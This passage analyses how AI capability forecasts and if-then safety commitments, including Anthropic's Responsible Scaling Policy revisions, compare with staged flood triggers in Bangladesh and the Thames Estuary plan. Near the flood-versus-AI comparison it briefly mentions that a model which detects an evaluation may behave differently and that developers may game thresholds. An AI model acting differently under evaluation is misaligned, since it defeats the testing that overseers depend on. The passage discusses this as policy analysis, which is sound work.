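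It is also unclear whether equal multiples of task length represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports METR's approach up to the lengths tested. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as temperature does with degrees Celsius. Without such units, whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the chosen scale.

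The measure may be much less meaningful for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a project taking a person-year is usually a bundle of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might already make steady progress on projects of any size. Agents could then complete year-long projects soon after month-long ones, much earlier than the table suggests. She thinks dividing up the work this way probably won't fully succeed, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task.

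Most of METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than ordinary work, with self-contained instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

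Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google had released on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's chart could still be accurate for the tasks on it, so its usefulness for a policy depends heavily on which tasks the policy concerns. A benchmark of checkable tasks may be a fair guide to the danger of AI breaking into computer systems, since a break-in has a checkable result, but it would be a poor guide to when AI can run a company.

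Some of the best evidence is not public. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, but a regulator relying on a trigger for AI-driven research would also need access to the underlying figures.

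### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027 and superhuman systems soon follow. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so readers who treated 2027 as the central forecast expected events earlier than the authors did.

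Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. In 2026 he and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier, then slightly earlier again later that year.

Early measurements had fallen short of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2025, users commenting in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the best score on a software benchmark was about 75%, whereas the scenario had projected 85% by the end of that month. One of them read the scenario's curve as requiring an 80% task time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had recently reached 25 minutes, and the record was only 1.5 hours by April 2026.

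By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up in research at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He summarises METR's assessment as finding that the company's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. But by Naam's figures, the scenario's task time horizons were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had recorded on internal work. Whether progress is ahead of the scenario or behind it therefore depends on the measure.

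Forecasters who already use all their evidence should still revise their dates as new information arrives, sometimes earlier and sometimes later, in a direction they cannot predict. The *AI 2027* revisions seem to fit this pattern better than the tournament's AI forecasts, which all erred towards slow progress. Sarma and colleagues consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 to be "of limited operational consequence", which is reasonable for long-term investment in expertise. But many safeguards take less than three years to build, and a law whose start date was tied to Kokotajlo's forecast would have needed amending at least twice in about a year.

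### RAND's ranking of signals

Since the dates are unstable, Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence behind them instead.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for more capable AI, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational, and bubbles occur |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the participants are a biased sample |
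| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Depends on current methods and benchmarks |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter greatly |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Researchers disagree about how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws are the regular improvements in model performance that come with more computing power and data. "Robustness" here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

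The third "high" rating is the most doubtful. Forecasters read the same news and often know one another, which Sarma and colleagues warn can produce correlated errors. The companies that invest the most also tend to predict the earliest arrival, so capital investment and published forecasts are not fully independent either.

Growth in computing power deserves its rating, but it is several steps away from any harm. The ranking therefore gives policymakers an awkward choice between signals they can measure well and signals that relate closely to danger. The RAND report, which covers demonstrated capabilities separately, argues that security policy should respond mainly to these capabilities but cautions against making them automatic tripwires.

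### Using probabilities of catastrophe in policy

The least testable forecasts concern catastrophe itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on them. They examine three ways of arriving at such a probability:

- Counting past cases, as insurers do, fails because there is no agreed base rate, and analogies with earlier technologies or extinct animals are too loose to supply one.
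- Calculating from a theory works for asteroids, because physicists understand orbits. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI would behave in society.
- Asking people for their judgement is the only method left, and there is no way to check whether those people are any good at forecasting such an event.

The existential-risk tournament illustrates the third problem. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, hardly narrowed the gap. Near-term accuracy did not help settle the disagreement, because participants who did better on near-term questions held much the same views on extinction as everyone else. A good general record would prove little about the accuracy of an extinction forecast, since a forecaster can do well on hundreds of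 ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of ten about a very rare event.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on private intuition is not such a reason. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and policymaking that responds faster to new evidence.

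A decision about a dangerous technology implies a probability of harm even if nobody states one. Under the cost-loss rule, allowing the technology to proceed implies that *p* is below C/L, and stopping it implies that *p* is above. A minister who calls the risk "too speculative" has still made an estimate, but nobody can challenge it because it is unstated. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a number for a one-off event is a clearer version of words such as "unlikely", which people already use. If forecasts are too unreliable to justify an estimate of 3%, they are also too unreliable to justify an estimate of zero.

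Two unreliable estimates can still settle some decisions. Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe entirely. At a probability of 0.38%, it is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1/263 of the loss, and at 3%, if it costs less than about 1/33. The two estimates therefore lead to different decisions only when the cost falls between those fractions.

Much of the practical disagreement therefore concerns expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development. Testing models before release, securing them against theft and collecting incident reports cost little enough to be justified on either estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor could support many such measures for their other benefits. The reply shows that governments cannot avoid making a judgement about a long halt, but it does not show that the 3% estimate is any more trustworthy than the 0.38% one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right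 on that point, and a trigger based on the forecast probability of extinction would mostly reflect which forecasters the government had chosen.

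## Flood plans that act in stages

Flood agencies can check their forecasts every season, whereas nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases. The agencies know roughly how accuracy falls with lead time, and some have designed their plans around that decline. One plan paid poor households in Bangladesh a few days before a flood in 2020. Another schedules London's flood defences into the next century.

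### Paying before the flood

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster. Under forecast-based finance, also called anticipatory action, they agree on the trigger, the actions and the money beforehand, and a forecast that meets the trigger releases the money. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), from the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid (OCHA), describes a pilot scheme for monsoon floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund set aside $5.34 million, and a team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society monitored the forecasts.

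Five-day forecasts were more reliable than ten-day forecasts, but five days was too short to choose the recipients, move supplies and pay everyone. The designers therefore used both.

| | Readiness trigger | Activation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), 10 days ahead | Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre, 5 days ahead |
| Threshold | More than a 50% chance that the flow at Bahadurabad will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days | A forecast water level at Bahadurabad at least 0.85 m above the official danger level |
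| Actions | Selecting households, checking their mobile-money accounts, moving supplies to the districts | Paying $53 to each of 61,500 households; distributing livestock feed, storage drums and hygiene kits |

The cash came to about $3.3 million. The agencies had to return any unspent money if the activation trigger did not fire by 31 October, so a false alarm at the readiness stage would cost little more than staff time and transport. It could also reduce villagers' trust, because preparing meant telling them that a flood might be coming. In its document, OCHA warns agencies to manage those expectations from the outset.

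### July 2020

The UN approved the scheme on 26 June 2020. On 4 July, GloFAS forecast a more than 50% chance of a severe flood between 14 and 16 July, according to CERF, the emergency fund. The national five-day forecast that day showed the river falling, so anyone relying on it alone would have had no reason to prepare. The fund approved the money within four hours. Bank transfers would have been too slow, so the agencies had arranged to spend their own money first.

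On 11 July the national forecast showed the river passing the activation level on 15 July, and the agencies began paying. The river passed that level on 14 July, so the agencies had about three days. It peaked two days later and stayed above the level for six and a half days. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, reports that more than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening. The scheme eventually reached 321,715 of a planned 390,000 people directly, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

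In a later assessment, about 81% of recipients said the floods had affected them severely and another 18% slightly, so little of the money went to people who did not need it. The forecasts identified 133 unions, the smallest units of local government, as likely to suffer serious damage, close to the 129 on a later flood map. They were less accurate for individual districts, identifying 24 unions in Kurigram, where the map showed 41, and 55 in Jamalpur, where it showed 39.

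South Asia Times' *Early Warning* says there is strong evidence that recipients benefited. The main evaluation, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), found that households that received the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. It compared them with households that received no transfer, so it is evidence that the cash helped, but weaker evidence that sending it before the flood was better than sending it afterwards.

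### Hits, false alarms and misses

Before the season, the designers checked how the two triggers would have behaved since 1987. Hassan gives the results:

| | Activation level reached | Activation level not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness level reached | 2 (1988 and 2019) | 3 (1995, 2003 and 2004) |
| Readiness level not reached | 3 (including 2016 and 2017) | All other years |

Only two of the five readiness alarms would have led to a payment, and three other payments would have come without an alarm. Real forecasts may do worse, because the test appears to have compared GloFAS's modelled river flows with recorded water levels, which leaves out the error in forecasting ten days ahead. Eight events are also very few for estimating how often alarms lead to payments or how often payments come without an alarm.

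In this scheme, missed readiness alarms mattered more than false ones. If the activation trigger fired without a readiness alarm, the fund would still release the money, but the Red Cross could not make its cash payments and some supplies would probably arrive after the flood. That is a reason to set the readiness trigger lower and accept more false alarms. Staff at the Centre for Humanitarian Data tested the two models separately and together, and the agencies revised the thresholds in response. Hassan still describes the balance between frequent and accurate alarms as a main challenge.

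The trouble arose partly because the two models used different scales. A flow of 100,000 cubic metres a second was a one-in-five-year event in GloFAS, but between a 50-year and a 100-year flood according to measurements at the Bahadurabad gauge. Hassan recommends adjusting the GloFAS figures to match the gauge.

The activation trigger had a thin safety margin. Surveys of one flood-prone area had found that at about 1 metre above the danger level, water reached the floors of houses and people began to leave. Five-day forecasts were typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers set the trigger 15 centimetres lower, at 0.85 metres. But Hassan found that forecasts four and five days ahead were about 30 to 40 centimetres too low. A five-day forecast would therefore have shown a 1-metre flood at 0.6 or 0.7 metres, and the trigger would not have fired until the forecast improved. In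 2020, forecasts up to three days ahead were accurate to within 15 centimetres.

The trigger also failed to fire for a real flood. On 29 June, three days after the UN approved the scheme, the river passed the activation level and stayed above it for 39 hours. Hassan explains that the flood did not qualify because the monitoring team looked for a predicted duration of 72 hours. OCHA's published wording requires three days for readiness but sets no minimum duration for activation, so readers could reasonably have expected a payment.

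Not paying in June was probably the better outcome. The fund guaranteed only one payment in two years, and the river had barely reached the trigger level. A June payment would have left no guaranteed money for the July flood, which rose 44 centimetres higher. When another wave passed the trigger level later in July, the guaranteed payment had already been used. If a trigger can fire only once, its threshold needs to be high enough that it fires only for a serious event.

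The river was also crossing the threshold more often. The designers wanted to act only in unusual years, but the river passed the 0.85-metre mark in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan puts the one-in-ten-year water level at 20.5 metres using records from 1964 to 2020, but records from 1991 onwards alone give 20.7 metres. Silt in the channel and climate change are possible causes. Even a trigger based on decades of measurements therefore needs a review clause.

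### The value of acting in stages

A simple example shows how much a second stage can add. Suppose preparing costs 2, paying out costs 20, and a payment that arrives in time prevents a loss of 100 if the flood comes. The later forecast confirms the early one 40% of the time, as in the Bangladesh record, and a confirmed flood arrives 80% of the time. For simplicity, assume that no flood comes unless the later forecast confirms it, and that a payment made without preparation arrives too late.

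| Response to the early forecast | Average cost | Average loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare and pay immediately | 22 | 32 | 10 |
| Prepare, then pay only if the later forecast confirms | 10 | 32 | 22 |

Staging more than doubles the gain because it avoids paying out in the 60% of cases where no confirmation comes. It also allows the early forecast to be much less accurate. Paying immediately is worthwhile only if the chance of confirmation is above 28%, whereas preparing is worthwhile above about 3%, because it costs 2 and allows a payment with an average net benefit of 60. This is the cost-loss rule applied separately to each step. Planners can take cheap, reversible steps on weak early signals, but they should wait for stronger evidence before taking expensive or permanent ones, as long as there is still time to act on it.

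After the 2020 flood, the Bangladesh Red Crescent and the World Food Programme wanted readiness to begin 15 days ahead, because the ten-day warning had given them only eight or nine days in practice. The example suggests that a much less reliable forecast could still justify preparing, but nobody had yet measured how often a 15-day warning would lead to activation. Hassan also points out that floodwater takes about two days to travel down this stretch of river. Agencies could start upstream and use the extra time for districts further down, even if the forecasts did not improve.

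### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

A flood barrier takes decades to plan and build, so London has to start long before a five-day forecast could warn of a flood. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. It covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London that staff close against storm tides. The plan is a well-known example of an adaptive pathway, a sequence of possible measures in which planners choose the next one as conditions change instead of deciding everything at the start.

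The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists a physical threshold for each stage. Its work must be finished before the estuary reaches that threshold. The deadlines below come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The "extreme tide" is the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, measured from Britain's standard reference height.

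| Threshold | Work to finish first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme tide above 5.24 m at Southend, near the sea | Raise walls downstream of the barrier by 0.3 to 0.6 m | 2040 |
| An average of 50 barrier closures a year | Raise walls upstream by about 0.5 m | 2050 |
| Extreme tide above 6.5 m at the barrier | Have a new or improved barrier working, and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m | 2070 |

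The limit on closures exists because staff need time between them for maintenance. Higher upstream walls let the Agency close the gates on fewer high tides.

The thresholds resemble state triggers, but acting only when the water reached them would be decades too late. The Agency has to forecast when that will happen and work backwards:

decision date = forecast date of reaching the threshold − time needed to plan and build

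For the barrier, that means choosing a design by 2040 to have it working by 2070. If the sea rises faster, the dates come earlier, but the required heights stay the same.

Suppose a sea wall will be too low once the sea has risen another 40 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 50 years, so planners have 20 years to decide. At 10 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 40 years, so they have 10. A rate only a quarter faster halves the time left to decide, because replacing the wall still takes 30 years. At about 13 millimetres a year, they would have to start immediately.

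### Reviews that moved the dates

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten (*Taking an adaptive approach*). The indicators include sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes in the area. The review published in 2021 found that the sea in the estuary had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with a baseline trend of 1.4 (Hatchwell, 2021). The sea there could rise by 1.15 metres by 2100 under a high climate change scenario (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021).

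After that review, the Environment Agency changed several dates in 2023, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains. It moved the deadline for raising upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The barrier still had to be ready by 2070, but the Agency moved the decision on it from 2050 to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval. This increased the gap between decision and operation from 20 years to 30. For the downstream walls, the Agency increased its planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Response times have to be forecast too, and the original estimates here were much too short.

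In 2012 the Agency favoured two of the barrier options. By 2023 the options had become so close in costs and benefits that it decided to keep them all open. It intends to secure land for every option until it chooses, because a site that someone else has built on may not be available in 2040. Some of the land will prove unnecessary, but securing it is much cheaper than building the wrong barrier. The Agency expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks by 2120, but is leaving that for later because current projections don't justify the expense.

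A single bad season does not change the plan's dates, because the Agency told Carbon Brief that the threshold for raising the upstream walls is an average over time. Staff closed the barrier 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013–14, which seemed to reach the threshold, but one such year did not count as crossing it. Averaging prevents false alarms from unusual weather, but it also means that a lasting change takes longer to recognise. A plan with decades of warning can usually tolerate that delay.

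The Environment Agency added the non-technical summary of the latest review, the 15-year monitoring review, to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), on 6 August 2026. Later that month, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because staff were closing the gates more often than expected. The IET, a professional body for engineers, gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion.

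If planning and building take 30 years, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020. The Agency had planned only to reassess the options by 2030. The barrier's threshold in the plan is a water level, but Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that heavier use has sped up wear on the structure. A barrier can therefore wear out before the water reaches that level, so planners need to apply whichever limit comes first.

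The Agency had earlier extended the barrier's expected life from 2030, the original designers' estimate, to 2070, citing better maintenance and new sea-level predictions, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding*. If London had fixed a replacement date of 2030 when the barrier opened in the 1980s, it might have spent billions of pounds decades too soon.

### Differences between floods and AI

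An AI trigger could use the same stages, but its designers would have less data for testing the thresholds. Floods recur, so the Bangladesh team could test their thresholds on decades of records, and they found that the readiness trigger would have missed most of the floods it was meant to catch. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, and smaller incidents are only a partial substitute.

The Environment Agency's choice of 6.5 metres as a threshold also does not affect how fast the sea rises. People do react to flood defences, for example by building homes behind a higher wall, but those homes do not change the tide gauge reading. They are one reason to monitor population as well as water. By contrast, an AI developer that faces expensive duties above a threshold has a reason to stay just below it or to choose a favourable test, and a model that detects an evaluation may behave differently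 during it.

AI capabilities also change faster than sea level. The Agency's five-yearly reviews suit a sea that rises by millimetres a year. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the task time horizons of AI models would double more than 16 times in five years.

Staging also depends on later forecasts being more reliable than early ones. Flood forecasts reliably improve as the water approaches, so the Bangladesh scheme could hold back most of its money until the last few days. AI capabilities, however, have become harder to measure as models have improved, so waiting may not bring clearer evidence. An AI developer that postpones burdensome safeguards until the evidence is strong needs some reason to expect strong evidence before the harm occurs.

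## If-then commitments and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The Environment Agency can use a tide gauge reading to look up which wall to raise next. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to write similar plans for their own models, using test results instead of water levels. Anthropic, which makes Claude, issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Its explanations of the changes show which parts of an AI trigger are hard to keep working.

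### Karnofsky's design

Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, and his Carnegie Endowment paper works through one in detail, for a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model has the dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, if its advice would give that user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests more than 10% as one reading of "substantial".

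Nobody can run the ideal test, because volunteers would have to build and release the weapon. Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes, from the most informative to the cheapest:

- Volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless organism.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises volunteers by text message. Researchers then turn the transcripts into quick tests for real models.
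- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology.

Developers mostly use simple tests such as written questions. Passing these is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either.

A developer that can't stop users from extracting such advice, or terrorists from stealing the model, should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky expects this to mean pausing development when tests suggest the capability is near.

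He also allows for an escape clause, under which a company could stop following its commitments if a rival that does not follow them is close to building more capable models. In 2024 he hoped this situation was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had shown interest in if-then commitments.

Karnofsky limits the method to harms that people can prevent in advance. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thinks noticing the problem and reacting may work better.

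### Agreeing on a condition without agreeing on a date

Karnofsky's central claim is that people who disagree about timing can accept the same commitment. Suppose testing costs 1 and the safeguards, which are needed only if the capability arrives, cost 20. Someone who gives the capability a 5% chance of arriving in the next five years expects to pay 2. Someone who gives it a 90% chance expects to pay 19, but thinks the safeguards are worth it.

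The agreement is easiest to keep while the capability looks remote to the sceptic. As models approach the threshold, his expected cost rises from 2 towards 21, which gives him a reason to dispute the test results. The two sides then argue about whether the capability has arrived, rather than when it will. Settling this requires a measurement they both trust, but Karnofsky acknowledged that the science was too young to produce one. He warned that many of the tests in use in 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

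In 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND advised governments to use indicators of AI progress for continuing assessment, not to trigger automatic responses. The signals they rated as most robust, such as growth in computing power, are only loosely related to any particular harm, so an automatic rule based on one could impose heavy burdens unnecessarily or fail to trigger a response when one is needed. The Bank of England would have made this kind of mistake if it had automatically raised interest rates when unemployment fell to 7%.

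But the Bank could safely wait, whereas people could misuse a dangerous model while officials are still assessing the evidence. A compromise would be to introduce temporary safeguards automatically at the threshold, then use human judgement to decide whether to keep them. If the alarm proved false, the safeguards would last only as long as the review.

### Specifying the near levels and leaving the later ones open

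The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that the first version defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the company could not tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away. The company also committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to keep its promises, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper.

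Leaving the distant levels open was a sensible response to poor long-range forecasts. The Environment Agency has also postponed its choice of a new Thames Barrier, but it set a fixed deadline for deciding. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a deadline was a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

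Anthropic had difficulty carrying out the tests even for the levels it had specified. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

The original policy's safety margin posed a more fundamental problem. The policy called for a sixfold margin in scale between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous capability. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish such a margin and had relied on rough predictions instead. It concluded that it could not confidently predict a margin with its methods. A developer can therefore write a precise margin into its policy without being able to tell whether it is meeting that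 margin.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, removed the fixed margin. It also replaced tests named in advance with a general duty to show that models were far enough from each threshold, and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them, so reaching that level would now lead to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards.

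Some of these revisions corrected mistakes. Keeping a threshold that turned out to be too low would have wasted effort on safeguards. But a general duty to make a convincing case is harder for outsiders to check than a named test with a pass mark.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it has added safeguards as a precaution when models approached a threshold and it could not tell whether they had crossed it. It found the ASL-3 measures feasible at a reasonable cost. This experience is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work when the danger is close, the safeguards are specified and one company can build them.

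In the same month, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That may be correct, but an outsider would see the same sequence of events if a company had lowered a standard because it could not meet it in time.

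### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at each threshold | Anthropic's duty, whatever its rivals do | Company plans, plus more demanding recommendations for the industry |
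| Pausing | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | A duty only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Future safeguards | Numbered levels, to be defined later | A "strong argument" that the risk is low |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Safety projects | No published roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

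Anthropic's own plans become less definite as capabilities advance. For models that could help someone with a basic scientific education make a known type of weapon, it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better. For AI that could automate research, it plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but says it cannot guarantee safety on its own. The earlier policy promised adequate safeguards and left the details for later, while the new one promises only work that Anthropic expects to be able to do.

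The roadmap sets goals by date. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

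Dates suit this kind of work because the company controls most of it and does not have to predict when a danger will arrive. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the target and used its own comparison to judge the result. Even if the company meets a goal early, the models that need the safeguard could arrive first, so dated projects complement a capability threshold but cannot replace it.

### Anthropic's reasons

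Anthropic gave four main reasons for the rewrite. Only some of them concern forecasting.

Anthropic had expected crossing a threshold to be a clear event, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high.

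When a test is much easier than the dangerous task, passing it becomes weaker evidence of danger as ordinary models improve. Suppose one model in ten has the dangerous capability, and every such model passes the test. If a tenth of the harmless models also pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to 53%. If nine-tenths of the harmless models pass, it raises the probability only to 11%. Even a perfect forecast in 2023 of how well models would score in 2026 would not have solved this problem, because it would still have been hard to tell from a score whether a model was dangerous.

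Anthropic supported a large trial in a biology laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial takes seven months, then at the doubling time METR measured for task time horizons in 2026, the newest models at the end could complete tasks nearly four times as long as those the tested model could complete.

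A trial result that arrives after newer models appear is still useful if it shows that the old model was dangerous, because the newer ones can presumably do whatever it could. But a finding that the old model was safe is only weak evidence that the newer ones are. Slow trials can therefore justify adding safeguards more easily than removing them. The length of a trial also adds to the response time of any rule that depends on its result.

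The third reason was slow government action. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help put safeguards in place. The policy was supposed to avoid forecasting, but this hope was an implicit political forecast over several years. By February 2026, the company thought that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, though it saw some progress in California, New York and the European Union, which had started to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Later that year, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cited a White House accord that advocated placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Political support can evidently shift within months, so a commitment that relies on it should specify what the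 company will do if the support does not come.

Anthropic argued that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Its example was SL5, a RAND security standard for withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND had described SL5 as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Under Karnofsky's design, that would be a reason to stop, because a developer that cannot protect a dangerous model is not supposed to build it. The example also goes further than Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which call for security roughly at the lower SL4 standard even for AI that can automate research.

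Anthropic's underlying reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument assumes that rivals would continue and that Anthropic's presence makes the outcome safer. Both could be true, but the company has a large financial interest in believing them.

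| Problem | Type of failure | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models pass the tests too | Measurement | Harder tests, with temporary safeguards while the evidence is unclear |
| Trials finish after newer models arrive | Speed of measurement | Keeping precautions in place until the result is known |
| Governments did not act as hoped | Forecasting | A fallback that does not depend on them |
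| A company that pauses alone loses ground | Incentives | Rules that also apply to rivals |

Better forecasts would have helped most with the third problem. They might also have shown Anthropic in 2023 that the strongest safeguards would be unattainable, but they would not have reduced the disadvantages of pausing alone.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out when the company must still delay. The rules apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

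| Situation | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
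| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation applies | No fixed duty; the company uses its judgement |

The last two rows follow from the wording of the first two. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Karnofsky's escape clause also took account of rivals, but with the opposite default. His clause required a delay unless a careless rival was close to overtaking, whereas version 3.4 requires one only if Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are either behind or careful. Companies keep their most advanced work secret, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to decide. Such uncertainty would have kept the duty to delay in force under Karnofsky's clause, but under version 3.4 it usually leaves Anthropic free to continue. Both conditions also require a forecast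 of what competitors will "soon" develop, so a trigger based on Anthropic's own models now depends on predictions about its competitors' models.

OpenAI has made a similar allowance. Its first Preparedness Framework barred it from deploying a model that still rated "high" for risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that still rated "critical". The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

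This clause depends on a release that has already happened, so outsiders can check it more easily than a forecast of a rival's progress. But if several companies adopted similar clauses, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry. Each company that relaxed its rules could also give the next one a reason to do the same.

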